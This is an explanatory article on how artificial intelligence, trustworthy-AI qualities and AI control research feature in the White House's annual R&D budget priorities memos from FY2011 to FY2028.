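# Artificial intelligence in the White House's annual R&D budget priorities memos

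## What the memos are, and how the Obama editions treated computing

In the research and development (R&D) priorities memo, two White House offices tell US federal agencies which R&D to favour in their next budgets. They send it most years, usually in summer. One is the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. The other is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget and so has a large say in how much of an agency's request is included. The two directors, or the people acting for them, sign the memo and address it to the heads of executive departments and agencies. The memo has grown from three pages in 2009 to fourteen in the latest edition, from July 2026.

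None of the six editions from Barack Obama's presidency mentions artificial intelligence (AI). The newest edition, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), puts "frontier" AI in its opening paragraph and tells agencies to treat a programme of AI for science as a central priority.

The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which runs a news service on science budgets, noted that the Clinton and Bush administrations had issued similar memos (AIP, 2010). One of these, *FY 2009 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Marburger and McMillin, 2007), updated the Bush administration's list of priorities with input from two White House science councils. On its Obama-era web page *R&D Budgets*, OSTP described its role as advising the president on the R&D budget, in partnership with OMB, and shaping priorities across the agencies with large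 science portfolios.

### One budget cycle

The US fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year it ends. Agencies start work on a budget well over a year before it takes effect. FY2017 is a useful example because AIP's *Obama Administration Outlines S&T Budget Priorities for FY 2017* (2015) gives most of the dates.

On 1 May 2015 OMB's director, Shaun Donovan, sent agencies the general budget guidance, telling them to come in 5 percent below the planning figure for FY2017 in the previous request. On 9 July he and OSTP's director, John Holdren, sent the R&D priorities memo. Agencies then had a few months to write their submissions to OMB, which are normally due in September (for FY2012 the deadline was 13 September 2010). OMB was to respond by late November, in a step known as the passback, and the president's request was to go to Congress in early February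 2016. Congress then writes the appropriations, the laws that set what agencies may spend. FY2017 began on 1 October 2016, but Congress did not pass most of its full-year appropriations until May 2017, 22 months after the memo was issued and after Obama had left office.

The memo's release date varies from year to year. In 2012 the joint memo came out on 6 June, less than three weeks after OMB's general guidance of 18 May. *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities*, from the Federation of Associations in Behavioral and Brain Sciences (FABBS), gives August as the usual month, but July is slightly more common among the editions since 2009. The FY2027 memo was unusually late, coming out on 23 September 2025. If agencies were working to the customary September deadline, they had already done most of their drafting by then. The National Science Foundation (NSF)'s *FY 2027 Budget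 Request to Congress* (2026) is dated 3 April 2026, about two months later than a request would traditionally appear.

### What a memo can and cannot do

An R&D priorities memo does not set funding amounts. AIP noted that the 2015 edition had no budget numbers and attributed this to uncertainty over the spending caps then in force. OMB gives the totals in separate guidance, and in several of these years it asked for reductions. In May 2012, AIP reported, OMB asked agencies for requests 5 percent below the earlier plan. Three weeks later the joint memo listed data research, clean energy and many other areas as priorities for the same agencies. When budgets are being cut, making one programme a priority mostly means taking money from another. The signatories acknowledged this by asking agencies to explain what they were taking from lower-priority work.

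A memo signals what the administration would like to fund, but it does not bind Congress, which ultimately sets the R&D budgets (McKenzie, 2025, *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027*).

Even within the executive branch, Kratsios and Vought only offer their budget priorities for agencies "to consider, as appropriate". The second signature gives the document some force, because OMB reviews every agency's submission before the president's request is final. In *Multi-Agency Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2017 Budget*, Holdren (2015) told agencies that proposals matching the list and showing coordination between agencies were "more likely to be prioritized", though this covers only one stage of a long process.

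The Obama memos also dealt with research that several agencies share, a narrower scope than the word "priorities" suggests. *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2014 Budget* (Zients and Holdren, 2012) expressly excluded anything within a single agency's purview. A technology could be a high priority at the Defense Department, for example, and still be missing from the memo.

### The editions since 2009

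OMB numbers its memoranda and lists them by year. The archived White House list from January 2021 covers the editions up to FY2022, and the White House's *Memoranda* page from January 2025 adds the Biden years. The table lists the OMB signatory first.

| Fiscal year | Number | Date | Signatories | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | M-09-27 | 4 August 2009 | Peter Orszag; John Holdren | Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2011 Budget |
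| 2012 | M-10-30 | 21 July 2010 | Peter Orszag; John Holdren | Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2012 Budget |
| 2013 | none found | | | |
| 2014 | M-12-15 | 6 June 2012 | Jeffrey Zients (acting); John Holdren | Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2014 Budget |
| 2015 | M-13-16 | 26 July 2013 | Sylvia Mathews Burwell; John Holdren | Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2015 Budget |
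| 2016 | M-14-11 | 18 July 2014 | Brian Deese (acting); John Holdren | Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2016 Budget |
| 2017 | M-15-16 | 9 July 2015 | Shaun Donovan; John Holdren | Multi-Agency Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2017 Budget |
| 2018 | none found | | | |
| 2019 | M-17-30 | 17 August 2017 | Mick Mulvaney; Michael Kratsios | Fiscal Year 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities |
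| 2020 | M-18-22 | 31 July 2018 | Mick Mulvaney; Michael Kratsios | FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities |
| 2021 | M-19-25 | 30 August 2019 | Russell Vought (acting); Kelvin Droegemeier | FY 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities |
| 2022 | M-20-29 | 14 August 2020 | Russell Vought; Kelvin Droegemeier | "R & D Guidance" in OMB's list |
| 2023 | M-21-32 | 27 August 2021 | Shalanda Young (acting); Eric Lander | Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2023 Budget |
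| 2024 | M-22-15 | 22 July 2022 | Shalanda Young; Alondra Nelson | Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2024 Budget |
| 2025 | M-23-20 | 17 August 2023 | Shalanda Young; Arati Prabhakar | Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget |
| 2026 | none found | | | |
| 2027 | M-25-34 | 23 September 2025 | Russell Vought; Michael Kratsios | Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities and Cross-Cutting Actions |
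| 2028 | M-26-16 | 21 July 2026 | Russell Vought; Michael Kratsios | Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation (subtitle omitted) |

That makes fifteen editions for eighteen fiscal years, so the phrase "annual memo" in the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) is slightly inaccurate. Gianchandani (2012), in *OMB, OSTP Specify Priorities for FY 2014*, wrote more carefully that the offices "typically" issue one each year.

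OMB's memo lists for the three gaps (2011, 2016 and 2024) skip no number, so a numbered R&D memo is unlikely to be missing from them. The two offices could still have issued a letter outside the numbered series, and no source states that they decided to issue nothing.

An online archive for researchers mislabels a file as OMB/OSTP's *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2013 Budget*. The file's embedded title is that of the FY2015 memo, and its creation date is 26 July 2013, the day the FY2015 memo came out. In the summer of 2011, agencies certainly received general guidance from OMB's director alone, Lew (2011), in *Fiscal Year 2013 Budget Guidance*. AIP reported that he wanted requests at least 5 percent below the 2011 appropriation, with further cuts identified to reach 10 percent.

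There is a better explanation for the missing FY2018 memo. In April 2016, OMB's *Requirements for the FY 2018 Budget Process* (2016) told agencies that the next president would submit that budget, that they owed no formal request in September, and that there would be no passback. A memo on what to put in the requests would have had little use.

The memo came out in the election years 2012 and 2020, when the sitting president was running for another term and could hope to send the budget himself. It did not come out in 2016, when Obama could not run again, or in 2024. Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race on 21 July, around the time the memo usually appears, may explain the 2024 gap, but this is only a guess. OMB did issue a separate memo on cybersecurity priorities for the FY2026 budget on 10 July 2024.

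### Four questions for any edition

Memos can mention AI in ways that mean very different things for an agency, so it helps to ask the same questions about each memo.

A memo may give AI its own heading or list it as an item under another subject, such as manufacturing or computing. A separate heading gives agencies a place to file AI proposals.

The FY2016 memo lists its eight priorities in alphabetical order, from advanced manufacturing to "R&D for informed policy-making", so an item's position doesn't indicate its rank.

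"Trustworthy AI" is the common label for a set of properties such as accuracy, robustness, fairness, explainability and security. The set changes from year to year, so the properties are a better guide than the label to which qualities of AI the signatories ask researchers to work on.

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including work on understanding, controlling and testing them. A memo can call for parts of this work without using the word "safety". The Obama memos do use the word, but about something else.

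### The Obama editions

None of the six memos mentions AI, so the table shows which of five related terms appear in each.

| Fiscal year | Artificial intelligence | Machine learning | Robotics | Big data | Cyber-physical systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2012 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2014 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 2015 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
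| 2016 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2017 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The first edition, *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2011 Budget* (Orszag and Holdren, 2009), dates from Obama's first summer in office and is mostly about economic recovery, energy, health and security. It treats computing as a tool for cutting health costs and as infrastructure that needs protection.

Robotics first appeared a year later, under economic growth. In *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2012 Budget*, Orszag and Holdren (2010) called for American leadership in robotics, flexible manufacturing and cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines and networks closely controlled by software, such as an automated power grid. They also asked the government's joint computing research programme, Networking and Information Technology R&D (NITRD), to improve the ability to "derive value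 and scientific inferences from enormous quantities of data". That roughly describes machine learning, though they did not use the term.

In 2012, Zients and Holdren wrote of a "Big Data revolution" and said that data analytics and basic computer science should come ahead of developing and buying large supercomputers. This ranking is the most specific instruction on computing in any Obama edition. In the next edition, *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2015 Budget*, Burwell and Holdren (2013) kept big data and added a clause on the privacy of personal data, but dropped the ranking. In *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2016 Budget*, Deese and Holdren (2014) put high-performance computing in the heading and asked agencies to promote innovation in it.

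Robotics stayed under manufacturing throughout. Deese and Holdren widened that heading to "Advanced manufacturing and industries of the future" and included robotics and cyber-physical systems among the enabling technologies. The first Trump administration later used "Industries of the Future" to name a group of technologies that included AI. In the last Obama edition, Holdren kept the heading, placing it fourth of nine, and tied cyber-physical systems to smart cities. That edition mentions big data twice, once for computing and once for the Precision Medicine Initiative, a plan to fit treatment to the individual patient.

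These memos also use the vocabulary of trust and safety, but for subjects other than AI. "Trustworthy" describes cyberspace. In 2010 it meant systems that could keep operating safely in an environment presumed to be already compromised, and from 2012 the word appears in the title of a federal cybersecurity research plan. Safety research appears most clearly under nanotechnology, where Zients and Holdren gave priority to a research strategy on environmental, health and safety risks alongside work on the technology itself. OSTP and OMB therefore already had the idea in 2012 that agencies should fund a technology and the study of its hazards in the same budget, but they had not yet applied it to AI.

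The significance of AI's absence from the memos is less clear. Federal agencies had funded AI research for decades, and plenty of work on robots or data analytics in 2013 would have involved machine learning, whatever its label in the budget. The memos show only that, as late as July 2015, the two offices did not treat AI as a category for budgeting across agencies.

That changed in October 2016, when the administration published a report on preparing for AI and a national AI research and development plan, which included a strategy on the safety and security of AI systems. By then the last Obama memo was fifteen months old, and OMB had already excused agencies from making formal budget requests that autumn. The next R&D priorities memo went out on 17 August 2017, under Donald Trump.

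## From "machine learning" to first place: the memos for fiscal years 2019 to 2025

The first R&D priorities memo of Donald Trump's presidency does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" either. *FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2017) sets out five priority areas. It comes closest to AI under "American Prosperity", where it lists six emerging technologies that "may well have the highest potential to drive the economy": autonomous systems, biometrics, energy storage, gene editing, machine learning and quantum computing. The list is alphabetical, so its order does not indicate priority. Autonomous systems also appear under military technology.

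The memo instructed agencies to concentrate on basic research in the listed fields and reduce any funding that overlapped with industry's later-stage work, all without adding to the budget. Technology companies were already spending heavily on machine learning in 2017, so an agency could have had trouble defending an applied project.

Under "American Security", Mulvaney and Kratsios asked for special attention to research supporting the "safe and secure integration into society of new technologies". They didn't say which technologies, so the phrase could apply equally well to machine learning, drones or gene editing.

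A year later, Mulvaney and Kratsios (2018) gave AI a shared heading in *FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, listing "American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Information Sciences, and Strategic Computing" second of eight areas. The government technology news site MeriTalk noted in *White House R&D Memo Highlights AI, Quantum, Connectivity, and Modernization* that this area was new. Agencies were now to invest in applied as well as fundamental AI research, including machine learning, autonomous systems and "applications at the human-technology frontier", a phrase NSF has used for research on how technology changes work.

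The 2018 memo does not address whether AI systems in general are trustworthy or safe, although it pairs some specific technologies with research on their hazards, as the Obama memos had done with nanotechnology. Mulvaney and Kratsios wanted research on bringing self-driving vehicles and drones safely onto roads and into airspace, and they listed "emerging threats from autonomous systems" among the dangers to critical infrastructure. For agriculture, they asked for research on the safety of gene-edited microorganisms, plants and animals.

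### 2019: safety and ethics by reference

On 11 February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which the Federal Register published as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In Section 4, he directed the heads of agencies that fund AI research to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority", in accordance with the R&D priorities memos, and to budget an amount suited to that priority.

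He also required agencies to send OMB and OSTP their plans for AI through NITRD, the joint computing research programme, once the president's budget request had gone to Congress. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they were to identify the programmes concerned and estimate what each would spend. The order provided no money, and the phrase "as appropriate to their respective agencies' missions" left agency heads a good deal of discretion.

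Trust is a theme of the order, mostly in the sense of public confidence. One of its five principles is to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" while protecting civil liberties and privacy. Trump also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, to plan for technical standards to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems" that use AI.

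The AI passage in the next memo uses none of this vocabulary. In *Fiscal Year 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Droegemeier (2019) put AI under "American Leadership in Industries of the Future", the second of five priorities, in a paragraph shared with quantum science and computing. In the paragraph's only sentence on AI, they wrote that agencies should prioritise basic and applied research consistent with the 2019 order and with "the eight strategies" in that year's update of the national AI research and development plan.

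Safety and ethics appeared only in the plan, where two of the eight strategies covered them. One addressed the ethical, legal and social risks of AI, and the other the safety and security of AI systems. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* reaffirmed all eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration. In it, NITRD described the safety strategy as research on designing systems that are "trustworthy, reliable, dependable, and safe", on testing and verifying how they work, and on protecting them from cyberattack.

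This is a weak way to make something a priority. An agency could cite the memo to justify funding AI safety research, but it could also cite it to justify spending all its AI money on faster algorithms, since long-term fundamental research is another of the eight strategies. The safety strategy was also not new in 2019, as it dates from the Obama administration's 2016 plan.

### 2020: the most detailed AI paragraph

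The FY2022 memo shows why a priority's place in the list is a poor guide to its importance. Five months into the COVID-19 emergency, Vought and Droegemeier (2020) listed public health first and the Industries of the Future second in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*. They called public health "a top priority" but wrote that the Industries of the Future "remain the Administration's top R&D priority". By then that name covered AI, quantum information science, advanced communications, advanced manufacturing and biotechnology.

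AIP reported that the memo prioritised these industries for the third year in a row. That is fair if it refers to the technologies, but the phrase "Industries of the Future" does not appear in the 2018 memo.

AI now had its own paragraph, the first of those on individual industries. Vought and Droegemeier began with basic research and named seven topics, including "research on ethical issues of AI", "secure and trustworthy AI" and "scalable and robust AI". They then covered applications, mostly in medicine because of the pandemic, and infrastructure such as national institutes, shared data and testbeds where researchers could evaluate AI systems.

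The last sentence of the paragraph gives priority to measures, evaluation methods and standards for AI, including "quantification of trustworthy AI in dimensions of accuracy, fairness, robustness, explainability, and transparency". To quantify robustness, for example, a researcher might record how far a system's accuracy falls when its inputs are noisy or someone has tampered with them. To quantify fairness, the researcher might measure the difference in error rates between groups of people. Without measures like these, a government buyer has no good way to check whether a system is trustworthy.

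The paragraph covers some AI safety work without using the word "safe", because testing and evaluation are part of safety research and explainability is closely related to understanding what a system is doing. It does not cover how people would keep control of a system that behaved badly.

Vought and Droegemeier also recalled Trump's commitment to double non-defence funding for AI and quantum science by FY2022. Their AI guidance for the FY2022 budget was the most technically specific of the seven editions, but Trump lost the election that November, and Joe Biden sent Congress the budget request.

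### 2021 and 2022: AI among the critical technologies

Biden's first memo, for FY2023, kept AI but moved it to a different part of the list. *White House Issues R&D Priorities for FY 2023* (American Educational Research Association, 2021) lists the memo's five themes: pandemics, climate change, critical and emerging technologies, equity, and national security with economic resilience. AI was the first of eight technologies under the third theme, followed by quantum information science and advanced communications. The Trump administration's list of industries began with the same three, in the same order. *White House Sets R&D Priorities Across Agencies* (Schwarber, 2021) includes promoting such technologies among the priorities that Biden's officials carried over.

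Ballard (2021), in *White House provides R&D guidance for FY23 budget*, reproduced the passage on AI. The White House told agencies to prioritise fundamental research and translational research, which carries laboratory results into use, in line with the administration's priorities for "robust, safe, secure, and privacy-preserving machine learning". This is the first of the AI passages to list "safe" as a quality of AI itself. It leaves out the word "trustworthy", as well as fairness, explainability and the request for ways to measure them.

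Agencies were still working on these things. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022), the FY2023 edition of the yearly NITRD report to Congress on federal computing research, matches agency programmes to the memo's themes. Under climate change it lists an institute, backed by NSF and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, for research on trustworthy AI in weather and ocean science. The council also used "Trustworthy AI" as one of its themes for grouping the national AI research institutes.

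The council matched programmes to White House priorities loosely, so an agency's claim that a programme supports a priority calls for some caution. One programme, run by NIST and the intelligence community's research agency, looks for Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in an AI system. Although this is plainly research on secure AI, the council filed it under the goal to "grow our inclusive 21st-century digital economy".

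The word "trustworthy" returned to the AI passage in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2024 Budget* (Young and Nelson, 2022) lists "Trustworthy artificial intelligence" first among twelve technologies under "Advancing national security and technological competitiveness", the fourth of seven areas. Young and Nelson wanted AI research to aim for systems that are "trustworthy, equitable, robust, safe, secure" and that protect people's rights and privacy. They also told agencies to work against bias and discrimination in all twelve technologies.

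The same section has a paragraph on catastrophic risks that does not mention AI. Young and Nelson wrote of "risks associated with biological, nuclear, and cyber weapons", then made specific requests on biosecurity, nuclear accidents, arms control and the defence of networks. According to Schwarber, the previous year's memo covered the same three kinds of risk.

The section can be read more broadly. It opens with the aim of "reducing catastrophic risks from current and emerging technologies", AI comes first in the list of emerging technologies a few lines later, and the word "including" shows that the list of weapons is not exhaustive. An agency could have used this to justify work on catastrophic risks from AI. But the agencies also saw a page of detailed requests on other dangers, so they had little reason to think that OSTP and OMB wanted such a proposal. In 2022 the two offices treated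 safety as one of several qualities a good AI system should have, and they associated catastrophic risks with other technologies.

### 2023: first on the list

The FY2025 memo is only four pages long, and AIP noted that this was less than half the length of the one before. Young and Prabhakar (2023), in *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget*, opened their seven priorities with "trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) technology that protects people's rights and safety". Agencies were to fund research for three purposes:

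- to build tools and methods, and involve communities, so as to guide the design of rules and enforcement against AI's threats;
- to try out new uses of AI in government and public services, and assess the results;
- to develop "trustworthy, powerful advanced AI systems" that would help with national goals.

The first purpose is the most unusual. In 2020 Vought and Droegemeier had asked for technology to help regulators check the safety of advanced forms of transport. Young and Prabhakar extended the idea to AI as a whole. The United States had no general AI law to enforce at the time, so some of the research would have had to come before the rules it was meant to inform. Young and Prabhakar also included a wide range of threats, covering those to "truth, trust, and democracy", safety, security, privacy, civil rights and economic opportunity.

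A separate item, under global security, asked agencies to address the effects of autonomous systems and AI on national security, but gave no detail. The neighbouring item, on emerging security risks, gave biosafety, biosecurity and nuclear weapons as examples. AI was now listed next to catastrophic risks, but still separately from them.

Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023) led with AI's position at the top of the list. Given the 2020 memo, position alone shouldn't count for much, and Young and Prabhakar did not say that their order was a ranking. Better evidence that AI had gained importance is that it had its own heading for the first time, having been one of twelve technologies a year earlier. The memo's opening paragraph also includes "realizing the benefits of artificial intelligence while managing its risks" among the nation's main aspirations.

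The most likely reason is the events of the previous nine months. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made AI a general political concern. NITRD announced the updated national AI research plan on 23 May 2023. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies, and the memo followed on 17 August. Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI at the end of October. In the memo, Young and Prabhakar did not mention ChatGPT or the companies, and wrote only that AI was "one of the most powerful technologies of our time".

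It was unclear how much the new position could do for agencies' budgets. Congress had just capped spending in the June 2023 deal to raise the federal debt ceiling, and Young and Prabhakar warned that "clear choices" would be necessary. They asked agencies to include an addendum with each submission showing how the amounts requested served the priorities, whereas in 2022 agencies only had to note where they addressed them. Lewis-Burke Associates, a Washington firm that advises research institutions, thought the memo might have less effect than usual because it came late, when many requests were well advanced (*Biden Administration Announces FY 2025 Research and Development Priorities*, 2023).

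### Was Trump the first president to make AI a priority?

In a fact sheet of 11 February 2020, OSTP called Trump the "first President in American history" to include AI and quantum information science among an administration's R&D priorities. The claim about AI is partly right, depending on what counts as a priority and on the year.

If the claim means a place in the joint memo, Trump was ahead of Obama, none of whose six memos mentions AI. Trump's first memo to name AI was the one from July 2018. The White House later listed the 2017 memo among its AI policy documents, but that memo uses only the terms "machine learning" and "autonomous systems". Machine learning is the main method in modern AI, so the difference in substance is small, but the two offices were still telling agencies to look for different things. The phrase "in American history" also covers the Clinton and Bush memos, which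 a comparison with Obama leaves out.

An earlier version of the claim was more careful. In May 2018 the White House wrote, accurately, that the 2017 memo had directed agencies to emerging technologies "including machine learning and autonomous systems". It said the president's FY2019 budget request, from early 2018, was the first to designate AI as an R&D priority. By that account, the term appeared in the budget request several months before it appeared in a memo, although the memo is supposed to guide the request.

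The claim is wrong in a broader sense, given the 2016 research plan. OSTP's exit memo at the end of Obama's term also listed AI and machine learning among the frontiers where future investment would drive innovation (Benton Institute, *OSTP Exit Memo*). The Trump memos were first only in giving agencies instructions on AI for their next budget submissions, which neither earlier document did.

### Where "trustworthy AI" came from

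The phrase "trustworthy AI" entered the memos under Trump, in August 2020, and Biden's first AI passage left it out. News coverage of the 2023 memo could easily give the impression that the phrase was Biden's, because Axios put the word "trustworthy" in its first sentence and AIP saw a stronger emphasis on it than in the year before.

The table compares the qualities of AI named in the last four editions. It covers only the passages specifically about AI. The three earlier editions name no such qualities.

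| Quality | FY2022 (Trump) | FY2023 (Biden) | FY2024 (Biden) | FY2025 (Biden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Robust | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Secure | yes | yes | yes | security as something AI may threaten |
| Accurate | yes | no | no | no |
| Fair or equitable | yes | no | yes | no |
| Explainable, transparent | yes | no | no | no |
| Safe | no | yes | yes | safety as something to protect |
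| Privacy-preserving | no | yes | yes | privacy as something AI may threaten |
| Rights-preserving | no | no | yes | rights as something to protect |

Biden's officials added safety, privacy and rights, but stopped asking for accuracy, explainability and transparency by name. They also did not repeat the 2020 request for ways to measure trustworthiness. By 2023 most of the technical qualities were gone, and the memo was mainly about how AI might affect people and institutions. This gave social scientists and legal scholars more to work with than Trump's 2020 memo had, though the earlier memo would have been more helpful to an engineer looking for a definition of "trustworthy".

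## Control of AI, then AI for science: the memos for fiscal years 2027 and 2028

There was no memo for FY2026, so two years passed between the last Biden memo and the next one. By September 2025 Trump was president again and Michael Kratsios, who had signed the 2017 and 2018 memos, was running OSTP. The memo that he and Russell Vought sent to agencies that month has five priorities. The first is leadership in "critical and emerging technologies", and AI is the first of six topics under it.

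The AI paragraph in the FY2027 memo is short, but it includes the first request in any edition for research on how people can control AI systems. The FY2028 memo, issued ten months later, omits that request and most other research on AI itself.

### The FY2027 paragraph, item by item

The paragraph begins with fundamental research into "novel AI paradigms and computing architectures" and then lists four areas of emphasis. Two are about making AI more capable or cheaper to build: new basic designs for AI systems, and techniques that perform well while learning from less data. The other two are AI safety research, though the paragraph doesn't call them that. One covers interpretability, controllability and steerability, which all concern how well people can understand and direct an AI system. The other covers adversarial robustness, resilience and security.

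Vought and Kratsios did not define these terms. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, later gave official definitions of interpretability and control in *AI Forge* (2026), its guide for university researchers. The other definitions in this list follow ordinary technical usage.

- Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people.
- Controllability is the extent to which people can keep a system doing what they intend, and correct or stop it when it does something else.
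- Steerability is how readily people can direct a system's behaviour, for example through instructions or by adjusting its internal workings.
- Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone is trying to make it fail, perhaps with deliberately misleading inputs.
- Resilience is the ability to keep working, or to recover, after a fault or an attack.
- Security means protecting the system, its code and its data from theft and tampering.

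Vought and Kratsios then listed applied uses of AI: scientific discovery, nuclear energy, quantum information science, space (including remote sensing and navigation) and "embodied AI", which covers robots, drones and self-driving cars. They finished by asking for better methods of evaluating qualities of AI such as reliability, accuracy and robustness, and for structured scientific datasets on which to train models.

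Elsewhere in the memo, AI is mostly a tool for gathering intelligence, studying the causes of disease or speeding up the discovery of materials. The closest thing to a safety requirement outside the AI paragraph is under defence, where the directors asked for "trusted autonomy" in missile defence and "trusted space autonomy" in military satellites.

### What changed from the 2020 paragraph

This paragraph is clearly modeled on the one in the FY2022 memo, which Vought also signed. The two contain nearly the same request for data-efficient, high-performance methods and nearly the same idea of measuring an AI system's qualities.

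| Subject | FY2022 (August 2020) | FY2027 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic methods | Data-efficient, high-performance machine learning | Data-efficient, high-performance AI; new architectures |
| Robustness and security | "Secure and trustworthy AI"; "scalable and robust AI" | Adversarial robustness, resilience and security |
| Understanding AI | Explainability and transparency, as things to measure | Interpretability, as a research topic |
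| Controlling AI | Not mentioned | Controllability and steerability |
| Ethics | "Research on ethical issues of AI" | Not mentioned |
| Qualities to measure | Accuracy, fairness, robustness, explainability, transparency | Reliability, accuracy, robustness |
| Applications | Mostly medicine | Science, energy, quantum, space, robotics |
| Shared resources | Institutes, data and testbeds | Scientific datasets |

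Interpretability overlaps heavily with "explainability" and "transparency", so the loss of those two terms matters less than it may seem. Interpretability was now itself a subject of research, whereas in 2020 explainability was only one of several qualities to measure.

Nothing replaced fairness or ethics. The memo's introduction suggests why. It criticizes federal investments "weighed down by woke ideology and diversity, equity, and inclusion initiatives". An agency that read this would have been unlikely to present a study of biased error rates as a White House priority.

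The disappearance of "trustworthy" is harder to explain, since Trump's 2019 executive order and the 2020 memo had both used it. The word may have come to sound like Biden's policy after his officials put it at the top of their own list, but this is a guess. The FY2027 paragraph offered less than its 2020 counterpart to people who study AI's effects on society, and more to people working on how to understand and control AI systems.

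### The AI Action Plan

The new vocabulary came from *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House had published two months earlier, on 23 July 2025. One of its headings calls for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to the plan, as quoted by the military news site Breaking Defense, developers know in general how large language models work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes the models hard to rely on in defence and other uses where lives are at stake.

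The plan called for DARPA to lead a technology programme on all three subjects, together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre at NIST. It also called for including these subjects in a forthcoming national AI research plan, and for several departments to hold "AI hackathons", at which outsiders would test AI systems.

Outside researchers liked this part of the plan. Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS called it "great to see" and asked for further work on problems that industry neglects, such as how multiple AI agents interact. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation placed the passage "at the heart" of the plan, though it is only one heading among many.

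The FY2027 memo extended the request beyond the agencies named in the plan. Any agency that funded AI research could now cite a budget priority when it asked OMB for money to study interpretability or control. Press coverage focused more on AI's prominence, although Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) quoted all four research areas.

### FY2028: AI as a scientific instrument

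In July 2026 Kratsios and Vought wrote about AI very differently. The entry labelled "AI" in their list of national missions is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy is to connect federal supercomputers, AI systems, laboratory instruments and datasets in a single platform.

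According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios, the department signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025 and published 26 scientific challenges in February 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that more than 15 agencies were participating.

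The FY2028 memo tells agencies to treat support for the mission as "a central R&D priority" and sets out four kinds of work to fund.

The first is research that uses AI as a new instrument of discovery. Agencies are to turn down projects that promise only small gains, or whose applicants cannot explain why they need AI. According to the memo's companion report, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a suitable problem has a very large number of possible answers, plenty of structured data and a clear measure of progress. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all three conditions.

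Scientific foundation models come next. These are large models trained on data from a particular field, such as materials or fusion. Kratsios and Vought argued that no single research group can assemble the data and computing power for such models, so the government should help build them as shared resources.

The third priority is data. Agencies should open up their own datasets and reward researchers for saving records they would usually abandon, including those from failed experiments.

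The last item is integrating AI with laboratory equipment. The memo describes a closed loop in which the AI proposes a hypothesis, runs the experiment, interprets the results and uses them to plan the next round, without waiting for a person. Kratsios gave the example of the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an automated facility that makes inorganic materials. He thought such laboratories could cut the time from discovering a material to using it, now around 20 years, by a factor of ten.

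A separate item under research infrastructure covers computing power. Agencies should make it easier for students and small teams to use advanced computers. They should build what the market does not offer, such as highly secure data centres for sensitive research, and consider buying commercial capacity where it is cost-effective.

Most of this grew out of two items in the FY2027 paragraph, AI for scientific discovery and scientific datasets. The directors explained that the Genesis Mission should apply AI across the sciences rather than "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". In the companion report, Kratsios wrote more bluntly that the government's contribution "is not funding AI in the abstract". He noted that American companies had committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025.

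### What the FY2028 memo leaves out

The fourteen-page FY2028 memo does not name interpretability, controllability, steerability or adversarial robustness, and it does not call for research on evaluating AI systems. It uses similar words with other meanings. "Autonomous control" refers to AI running experiments, "interpret" describes what AI should do with the results, and the passages on evaluation are mainly about whether grant programmes work.

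The White House may have lost interest in this research, left it to other policies, or expected companies to do it.

In the fiscal year 2028 memo, Kratsios and Vought removed research on AI as a subject, including the safety topics they had listed in the previous edition. This could reflect a loss of interest in safety, but they also dropped new AI architectures and data-efficient methods, and that doesn't imply the administration had turned against more capable AI. The memo's origin may have contributed to the change. The White House issued it as an annex to *Science: A New Golden Age*, which is about reforming science, so AI naturally appeared mainly as something scientists use.

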